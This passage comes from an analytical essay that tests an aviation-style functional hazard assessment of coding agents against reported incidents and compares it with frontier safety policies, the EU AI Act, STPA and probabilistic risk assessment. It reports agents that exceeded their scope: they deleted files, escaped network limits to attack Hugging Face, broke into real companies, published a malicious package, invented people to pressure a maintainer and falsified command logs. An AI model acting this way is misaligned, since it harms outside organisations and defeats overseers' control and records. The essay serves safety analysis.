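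Vanlightly writes that a few days later Google's coding agent Gemini CLI deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, who was only trying it out. This is another case of row 6, in the hobby setting, where the rating is minor on the assumption that the owner keeps a copy.

### Harm that a user wanted

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in its summary of the report, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

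No row of the table covers this. The agent read its instructions and ran the commands, and from its users' point of view nothing failed. "Done when not asked" does not apply, because the users did ask. The trial had already found this gap. The possible remedy is a separate function that judges whether a request is safe, but here it would have been working from false information, because the group misled Claude about the purpose of the work.

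On 30 October 2026, Chainalysis, which analyses blockchain transactions, disclosed that an outsider had used AI agents to get into its internal systems and access customers' names, email addresses and roles (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident*). According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), the AI company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent seeking its cloud credentials, while related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies.

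Some cases are hard to classify from outside. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an agent that allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data. If a person directed the agent to do this, the table does not cover the case, just as it does not cover the espionage campaign. If the agent exceeded its instructions, the case falls under "done when not asked". The victim suffers the same breach either way, and often only the operator knows whether the agent was following instructions.

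### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden item of data. The agents were to work separately, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. About 1,200 found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

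The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained limited private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents could already produce the flag, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. The severity grade is the same on either account, but the remedy might differ,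 because hiding the solutions better would do little about agents that were studying the scorer.

Row 7 of the trial table, in which the agent changes a system that the request did not cover, covers this case. Its grade for unattended work was catastrophic, but would have been lower if the agent could reach only a few named computers. OpenAI had set a similar limit by letting its agents use the network only to install software packages, but the agents got past it. An assessor should therefore lower the grade only with evidence that the agent cannot get past the limit.

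The delay in noticing was also much longer than the periods of unsupervised work that the trial considered. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, during a training run, 54 days before the alarm. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not know how significant it was.

The trial assessment also covered only one way for agents to fail together, a flaw in the weights they share. On the message board, agents cooperated and divided up the work, and a single agent sent an estimated 10% of the assignments during its active periods. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the others. An analysis of one agent's behavior cannot identify this kind of cooperation as a hazard.

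The trial used row 10 to derive a requirement that ordinary software should log which commands ran. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were false in places, because agents had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases they saw were small. The requirement is still sound, but it should also state that the agent must not be able to influence the log.

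Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. Because of the volume of material, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the counts are best read as estimates.

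### Tests that reached the live internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The task in each was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a flag. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the environment, the access was there. The three models behaved differently:

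- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional one. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a software package with hidden malicious code on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from there to get further into that company's systems.
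- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself once it had evidence that the target was real.

Row 7 covers these acts only if "not asked" has a clear meaning, and here it hardly did, because the instructions set no limits on where to look for the flag. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In the FAA's terms, the false statement in the instructions would be an error by the people who wrote them.

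The malicious package shows that the list of sub-functions was incomplete. The trial included "install outside packages" and assessed the effects of the agent installing a flawed one, but not of the agent publishing one, because publishing is not a normal step in the work the trial was meant to cover.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the 10 runs out of 122 that went beyond their scope, which included 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but notes that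 in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Row 7 covers the attempt to plant the code, but no row covers deceiving outsiders, because the trial's reporting sub-function concerns only what the agent tells its user. Even AISI, whose job is to find dangerous behaviour, had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had said which systems were in scope. That is plausible, but the later simulation suggests that stating the scope is not enough, since GPT-6 Astra occasionally attacked outside targets even after AISI had named the permitted ones.

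### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It had been looking online for information about the country's public spending on medicines. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

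Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in November, dates the breach to 19 June. OpenAI found it in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox for such reports. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described the breach as not very sophisticated. He agreed that it might never have become known without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites.

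The assignment had nothing to do with changing software, so the trial's function statement does not cover it. Judged by the act alone, the case is "reading done when not asked", one of the ten combinations the trial table left out because they mostly repeat the effects of others. This combination differs from row 7, which describes an agent that changes a system, because here the agent only read. If the trial had included it, the grade would have been "no safety effect", because the FAA's classes do not cover breaches of confidential data, yet the Australian government regarded the case as serious enough for a task force.

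### How the table did

| Case | The agent's assignment | Closest match in the trial table | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Build an application, with live changes frozen | Row 6 (deletes too much) and row 10 (false report) | Predicted |
| Espionage campaign | Break-ins that its users wanted | None | Missed |
| Hugging Face | Solve hacking tasks in isolation | Row 7; nothing on agents cooperating | Reached only through "done when not asked" |
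| Anthropic's tests | Break into fictional companies | Row 7; nothing on publishing packages | Reached only through "done when not asked" |
| AISI's tests | Break into a simulated network | Row 7; nothing on deceiving outsiders | Reached only through "done when not asked" |
| Medicare portal | Find spending figures | A combination that the table omits | Reached only through "done when not asked" |

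A stricter assessor would mark the last four as missed, because nobody had asked these agents to change software. The table would then cover one case in six.

The table works when the harm is a faulty version of the requested task. A coding agent may legitimately delete data, for example, and the failure words lead an assessor to ask what happens when it deletes too much. In the four test cases, the harmful acts were means to an end that the request did not mention. Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money for a phone number, which it wanted for an email account, which it needed to register with the package service. An assessor would not find those steps by asking how "break into this network" could go wrong.

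Across the test cases, many of the agents were stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the Hugging Face incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude had first failed to reach its fictional target. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the set-up made the task look impossible by permitted means.

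Row 1 of the trial table assumes that an agent that cannot open a file it needs "stops and says so", and grades this as minor at worst, but these agents did not stop. An assessor could therefore add a row for "cannot do the task, and continues by other means", which is much narrower than "done when not asked". This row also leads to the design requirement that the agent should have a way to give up without a penalty. It would still miss some cases, because some of AISI's agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. Such a row is also easier to think of after the incidents.

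Four of the six cases arose in testing. OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the attack on Hugging Face, so no product assessment would have included it. The usual safeguards were off in the three hacking tests. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did, but this is the company's own judgement.

A functional hazard assessment could still cover such tests if the assessor treated the test set-up as the equipment. Its function might be "measure how well the model breaks into the simulated network, without contact with anything else". The assessor can write this down before the test begins, and any contact with an outside computer clearly departs from it. Asking "what if the isolation is missing?" would have led the assessor to call for checking every route to the internet and monitoring the test live. Anthropic lists both among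 the measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely.

### Run counts, ordinary use and undisclosed cases

Three of the investigations give some idea of how many runs or agents there were in total.

| Investigation | Total | Runs or agents involved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 141,006 runs that could have reached the internet | 6 | About 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI | 122 runs | 10 | About 1 in 12 |
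| Wijk and colleagues | Tens of thousands of agents | About 700 | Somewhere between 0.7% and 3.5% |

The rates for Anthropic and AISI differ by a factor of nearly 2,000. Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, while AISI counted any unsanctioned act on the live internet. The tests also differed in difficulty and in what the agents knew about their internet access. An assessor could justify widely different probabilities for row 7 depending on which rate they chose.

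None of the totals is in hours either, which the aviation limits require. If an assessor graded a break-in of the kind Anthropic found as hazardous, six in 141,006 runs would stay within 10⁻⁷ per hour only if the average run lasted at least 425 hours:

6 ÷ (141,006 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 425.

These are all records of tests, most of which asked the model to attack something. They do not show what share of requests to coding agents or general chat products is about coding, and so how much everyday use falls outside the trial's function statement. The share that falls outside would measure the gap in the table, though even a small share could matter. If a coding agent handled a million sessions a day and 1% had nothing to do with software, the table would have no row for 10,000 sessions a day. The share would also not reflect severity, since a harmless recipe and a dangerous medical answer count equally.

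The table matches reports from ordinary users better than it matches the six cases. In the collection by Al Hasan and Biswas, the most common failures included destructive operations and bypassed permissions, which correspond to rows 6 and 7. The six cases are prominent incidents chosen for this comparison, not a representative sample, so the proportion that the table predicted can't be used to estimate how well it would predict incidents in general.

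The published incidents are also an unrepresentative sample of those that happened. Anthropic found the break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed them. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically.

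Collections of incidents can leave out relevant cases and lack detail about causes and models. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger by the security company Manifold Security, with 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. The ledger includes only harmful acts that the operator did not intend, so the espionage campaign would not qualify. Testing the trial table against the ledger would therefore not reveal the kind of case that the table misses entirely. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose the incidents, fully explained the cause in 24%, and named the exact model and version in only 12%. For most of the rest, an assessor could add a row to the table but could not tell whether the model now in use still has the fault.

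## What developers, regulators and other hazard methods start from instead

A function list does not cover harm that a user wants to cause, and companies publish too few incidents, in too little detail, to fill the gap. Developers of frontier models start instead from a few kinds of disaster and ask whether a model could help cause one. EU lawmakers started from the maker's intended use, then wrote separate rules for models that have no single intended use. Two older hazard methods start from the losses people want to prevent and from what a system can do.

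### Capability thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes frontier safety policies as protocols for keeping the risks of the most advanced models at an acceptable level. METR proposed the idea in 2023 and counts twelve such policies in its survey. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all cover biological and chemical weapons and the automation of AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for cyber attack.

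The method has four steps:

1. The company names a kind of harm that it considers severe enough to plan for.
2. It works out what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm much more likely.
3. It turns that ability into a threshold and tests its models against it.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, or the testers cannot rule out that it has, the company applies stronger safeguards before going further.

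OpenAI, for example, calls its highest level for cyber attack "Critical". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a model at this level could, with suitable tools and access, find new vulnerabilities and develop attacks on secure systems without a person directing each step. In August 2026 OpenAI determined that its Astra models "may have" this ability. It then required its strictest security for all work involving Astra or cyber models, and kept a significant number of jobs paused until it could move them to environments that met the new standard.

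When Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model in 2024, it assumed that the model had triggered a dangerous-capability evaluation, meaning that the developers could not rule out the ability to cause a catastrophe. The Codex team's 2022 analysis instead rated weapons development as improbable because Codex could not yet write large programs. The worst fault of that analysis was that the rating became outdated as models improved, with nothing to signal the change. A threshold fixes this because the test result that changes the verdict is set in advance, and the developer has to show that the ability is absent.

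The logic is similar to aviation's separate analysis of hazards in the equipment itself, such as batteries and pressure bottles. An engineer can read a bottle's pressure off a data sheet, but a developer has to discover a model's dangerous ability by testing, and a low score may only mean that the testers did not bring the ability out. Anthropic's sketch assumes that the developers cannot rule out that the model deliberately underperforms on capability tests.

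Aircraft makers analyze equipment hazards alongside an FHA, while capability thresholds leave ordinary accidents to other parts of a developer's work. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework reserves thresholds for severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that deletes a company's database would cause far less harm than that.

The list of harms can be incomplete too. In the 2025 version, OpenAI set thresholds only for risks that met several criteria, including that the company could measure them. The measurability criterion is sensible for a policy that depends on tests, but it tends to exclude new kinds of harm. OpenAI treated long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as research topics without thresholds. Both were part of the attack on Hugging Face a year later. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls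 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them.

Tests of behaviour have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that none of the existing pre-deployment evaluations had captured, and OpenAI caught these failures early only because employees were already using it. The company paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

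### Limits that name neither a function nor a harm

OpenAI has since proposed a broader measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want common standards to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit.

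OpenAI favours basing the limits on perplexity, in combination with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. If a model gives the correct next pieces of text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

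Such a limit needs no list of functions or harms, so it could respond to growing ability that nobody had thought to test for. However, it does not identify what the model might damage or what to protect. InfoCom also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. For the first limit, OpenAI suggests criteria that focus on whether people can monitor what the model is doing. This is more useful for a hazard analysis because it concerns a specific safeguard.

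### What OpenAI wants shown before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. OpenAI wants the documents to eventually become safety cases, but calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

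The documents cover three subjects. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and a longer Chinese account, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describe the main requirements:

- Alignment training: the team checks the training tasks, both automatically and by hand, and repairs those that a model could pass by cheating. It also tracks whether the model recognises that it is being tested.
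- Containment: the team strengthens the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model works, and attacks it repeatedly to find gaps. Those attacks cover every service the model could touch during training. The team also keeps records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring: an automatic system watches for known kinds of misaligned behaviour. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses.

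卜 also describes how the company would review the documents. Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. If a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the case, the company has to be ready to pause all the runs it affects.

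Under either account, the team does not have to name the capabilities that the run is meant to produce. The case depends mainly on what the model can reach and whether people would notice misbehaviour. That suits a training run, because its operating conditions are bounded in a way that a product's are not. Engineers can also write down a function such as "keep the model from contact with anything outside the sandbox" before the run begins, and they can recognise when it is lost.

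Naming the target would still help reviewers compare what the team meant to teach with what the model learned. But the target would be a poor basis for deciding how strong the sandbox should be, since Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview acquired its hacking skill without any training on security tasks. The monitoring requirement also has a gap, because a system that looks for known kinds of misbehaviour relies on the same incomplete record of past failures as the tests do.

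The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models also try to break out of the sandbox, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had made such contact through their message board.

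At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether its protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access". Considering both improves on a threshold for capability alone, because an assessor can list access more reliably than capabilities. But OpenAI's own staff and its foundation's board make the judgement. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find significant limitations in the safety cases that AI alignment researchers have proposed. A safety case also applies only to a given use, so a case for a training run provides little evidence that a product is safe, because customers choose how to use the product.

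### GPT-6.1 Astra and the authorised scope

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI also announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal's account, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in one respect, as it was less likely to stop before finishing a task.

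OpenAI's testers were not carrying out an FHA, but their findings fit its categories closely.

| What OpenAI found | Equivalent in an FHA | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Stops short of finishing the task ("model laziness") | Partial or total loss of function | Better |
| Goes ahead without asking, or uses outside tools when this may be unsafe | Uncommanded operation | Worse |
| Gives a false account of what it did | Malfunction with no warning | Worse |

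The requirement "Stay within the authorised scope and report accurately" defines correct operation without defining the task. It applies to both a coding job and a search for spending figures, so it would have covered the breach of the Medicare portal, which the trial assessment's function statement did not cover. OpenAI also withheld a product because of this requirement. This is the strongest evidence in current practice that a developer can assess a general model's behaviour much as an engineer assesses a function, provided the function concerns the limits of the work.

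OpenAI's public reports lack two things that an aviation assessor would need. They give no figure for the standard that the model missed, and they compare the model with GPT-6 Astra, which itself attacked targets outside its scope in AISI's simulation. Being no worse than a predecessor is a weak requirement if the predecessor was not safe enough. The reports also do not appear to use severity classes, although using an unapproved tool matters far more on a hospital's network than on a hobbyist's computer.

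Severity classes would also help with a difficulty Jain described. An agent that pushes through obstacles finishes more work but is more likely to exceed its permissions. Brake engineers face a similar conflict. An automatic brake that responds too readily may engage during take-off, while one that responds too cautiously may not engage on landing, so they grade the two failures separately and set a limit for each. An assessor could do the same for an agent working on an online shop, grading an unfinished web page as minor and an unauthorised change to the payment system as major. The agent would then have to meet a much stricter limit for exceeding its permissions than for leaving work unfinished.

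### Intended purpose in European law

EU lawmakers built the AI Act around intended purpose. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* traces the idea to product safety law and quotes the definition, "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", which includes the context and conditions of use. The provider is the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, and it states the purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. An intended purpose defined this way is close to a function statement with operating conditions.

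A system's purpose determines whether the law treats it as high-risk, and so which requirements apply. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives an example from ordinary product law. Manufacturers of geotextiles, the permeable fabrics builders use to reinforce or drain the ground, follow one European standard when they sell the fabric for roads and another when they sell it for dams. In the AI Act, software for choosing among job applicants is high-risk because of its purpose. General software development is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a coding agent sold for that purpose would not normally be high-risk, even if a customer used it on an electricity grid.

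Providers of high-risk systems also have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, the maker of software that ranks job applicants might foresee that a manager would use it to decide whom to dismiss. An FHA has no such step. The rule works well when the intended purpose is narrow enough for an assessor to imagine how people are likely to depart from it, but for a general-purpose model, the assessor cannot say which uses fall outside the intended purpose.

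Boine and Rolnick show how long lawmakers took to accept that some systems have no intended purpose. In 2021, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, proposed stating this in the law and exempting such systems from its requirements. In May 2022, the Council instead proposed applying most of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that might have high-risk uses, unless the provider excluded those uses in its instructions. Boine and Rolnick expected that providers would simply add this exclusion. In November 2022, the Council postponed the question to later legislation, and OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later.

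Their main argument resembles the first condition on a function statement, that someone can write it before design:

1. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks and reduce them through design.
2. Suitable accuracy and suitable training data depend on what people will use the system for, and on whom.
3. The provider of a general-purpose model does not know these things when it develops the model.
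4. The provider cannot prepare for every use either, because there are too many and they would call for different data and methods.
5. A company or public body that later chooses a use does know the purpose, but it usually lacks the training data, the technical information and the money to meet the requirements.

Boine and Rolnick predicted that organisations in this position would ignore the rules, avoid general-purpose models in high-risk settings, or have to pay for further training and documentation, which a local school authority could hardly afford.

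They were writing about drafts, and the Act adopted in 2024 answers part of the objection. It defines a general-purpose model by its significant generality and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, without reference to purpose. The provider of such a model has separate duties, including giving technical information to companies that build on it. But a company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties. Step 5 therefore still matters, to an extent that depends on how much the model's developer discloses.

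Boine and Rolnick also dispute the assumption that harm depends only on the setting in which people use a system. Researchers took a model for discovering medicines, reversed the part that steered it away from toxic substances, and obtained 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. The model had a clear, narrow purpose, but the ability that made it useful also made it dangerous, as when a model that repairs software can also break into it. An assessor who started from the model's stated purpose would miss this hazard unless they also asked what other people could do with the same ability.

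### How the Code of Practice looks for systemic risks

For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act starts instead from systemic risk, which comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and could have large effects across the EU. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold is used only to select the models that need a closer look and, like perplexity, doesn't describe any function or harm.

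The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that every signatory with such a model has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation. The developer then looks for further risks by considering broad areas, such as public health and fundamental rights, and the model's capabilities, tendencies, tools and access. The developer works out scenarios in which harm could occur for each risk it identifies.

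This approach is better than a fixed list of thresholds because it includes a search for further risks. An assessor who considers an agent's tendencies and access as well as its abilities would have reason to ask whether it might use a password it finds. However, the Code does not specify how to decide when the search is complete, and developers do the searching themselves. Boine and Rolnick foresaw a problem with this kind of self-assessment under the earlier draft. Companies with similar systems disagree about the risks, and those that report more may reach the market later, which rewards companies for finding fewer.

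OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets the Code and a Californian law, and OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. Aesop Academy (2026) lists the risks the new document covers, which are essentially the Code's four. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the process applies to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internally deployed ones that might get round oversight. It probably would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were still being tested.

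### STPA on an agent that asks for approval

Leveson based System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on the view that accidents are failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as specified. An analyst could apply its four steps to, for example, an online shop's coding agent that has to ask an engineer for approval before it runs a command.

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them. The shop's losses might be missing orders, leaked customer data and damage to another company. One hazard would be that a command alters data the task does not cover.
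2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls what, and what information comes back. The engineer gives the agent requests and approvals. The agent sends commands to a program that runs them on the shop's computers, and the results return through the agent to the engineer.
3. Examine each control action for ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. Work out scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about, and write requirements to prevent them.

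In the third step, analysts use four standard questions. For the engineer's action "approve the command", they might produce the following:

| How a control action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The agent has found a way to stop a faulty price update, but the engineer is at lunch |
| Someone gives it when it causes a hazard | The engineer approves a clean-up that also deletes current orders |
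| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engineer approves a deletion before the backup has finished |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The engineer chooses "always allow" for one task, and the permission still applies a week later |

The fourth step is to work out why a competent engineer would approve the clean-up. The agent might have described the orders as temporary files because it misread a folder name. The approval window might show only the first line of a long command, or the request might be the eightieth that day. Each explanation leads to a design requirement. The program that runs the commands, not the agent, should show the exact command and the records it will change. Permissions should expire at the end of a task, and routine commands that cannot alter data should not need approval.

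The trial assessment missed these hazards because it covered only what the agent does, and approving a command is the engineer's job. STPA includes the engineer's approval in the system it analyses. It would have been useful for the 737 MAX, where the safety of a function depended on how quickly pilots responded. STPA also does not require a definition of a correct edit, which the function "make the changes the user asks for" could never provide.

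STPA requires a complete list of losses and an accurate control structure. If the analyst leaves damage to other companies off the list, the analysis won't lead to the case where a user directs the agent to break into them. The Hugging Face attack shows how a control structure can be wrong. An analyst would have drawn OpenAI's agents as separate, because they were designed that way, and would have missed the message board unless the analyst had asked in the fourth step how the agents might communicate. STPA also gives no probabilities, so an aircraft maker would still need another method to show that a catastrophic condition is rare enough.

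### The comparison with the aviation process

Fleming, Thomas and Leveson compared their STPA analysis of a wheel brake system with SAE's example analysis in ARP 4761. SAE's analysis leads to limits on how often the brakes may fail and to the redundancy needed to meet them, while the STPA analysis produces requirements on behaviour, such as when the automatic brakes and the crew must or must not act. They concluded that STPA had found hazards that the SAE process omitted, including flawed software requirements and unsafe interactions between parts that had not failed.

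Such a hazard contributed to an accident in Warsaw in 1993, when an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in a strong wind. The logic that prevented the ground spoilers and thrust reversers from operating in the air did not register the touchdown for several seconds, so braking started late. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The equipment had worked as specified, so an analysis limited to the failure rates of parts would not have identified the hazard.

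However, the comparison is weaker than a blind trial, because Leveson invented STPA and her team had SAE's published answer in front of them during the STPA analysis. SAE's example was also a teaching illustration that follows selected failures, not an aircraft maker's full assessment. Defenders of the standard process can reply that makers look for errors in requirements under a companion document, ARP4754A, and assess the crew's tasks elsewhere, so a hazard missing from the ARP 4761 example could still be identified when a real aircraft is developed. The comparison does show that the example's function-first analysis would not have found these hazards by itself.

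Researchers outside Leveson's group later found smaller differences. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how each part could fail, to a car's collision avoidance system. Both methods found almost all the types of hazard, but FMEA found more component failures and STPA found more software errors, which suggests using STPA alongside older methods. The study did not include an FHA, so it does not directly show how well an analysis of functions would have done.

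### STPA on AI systems

In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied STPA and FMEA to a text-to-image system. They examined data preparation, the combination of the image model with other models, and use. With each method, they found social and ethical hazards as well as functional ones, although neither was designed to find social or ethical ones. Many of the hazards came from interactions between models, between the product and its users, or between development teams. The researchers concluded that assessors should look beyond the model, especially when they know little about how it works.

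In a companion study the same year, *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who work on machine learning in industry about their first reactions to the two methods. The findings suggest that the methods could give structure to inconsistent risk assessments but would be difficult to fit into a fast-moving industry. These first impressions are evidence about whether companies would adopt the methods, but not about how many hazards the methods would find.

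*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* examines a system closer to a coding agent. It applies STPA to another group's published sketch of a safety case for controlling an AI agent that might work against its developer. The paper identifies causes of harm that a less structured approach might miss, and recommends STPA as a complement to capability thresholds. As with the brake comparison, nobody checked the result against a separate team's work on the same system. The evidence for STPA's usefulness on frontier models therefore consists of case studies that identified plausible hazards but did not measure how many they missed.

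### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment traces the sequences of events that lead to an accident and estimates how likely and how severe each one is. It gained prominence in the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate how likely a reactor's core is to be damaged. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for general-purpose AI, with a workbook that guides assessors through it.

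Wisakanto and colleagues start from what they call aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its affordances, meaning what its tools and surroundings allow it to do. The assessor uses a taxonomy of these aspects to look for hazards, then traces how each hazard could lead to harm in society. The standard method instead divides a system into parts. An assessor of a power grid, for example, can draw its generators, lines and breakers, find the failure rate of each, and combine the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a neural network does not divide into parts like this. Its behaviour can also change with further training or a new release, and an AI system may fail in ways that no diagram includes.

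Because there is little history to learn from, assessors estimate broad bands, typically orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind them. Suppose one path to harm is that a coding agent finds a password in a project folder, tries it on the customer database, gets in, and escapes the notice of a monitor. An assessor might estimate the following:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
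|---|---|---|
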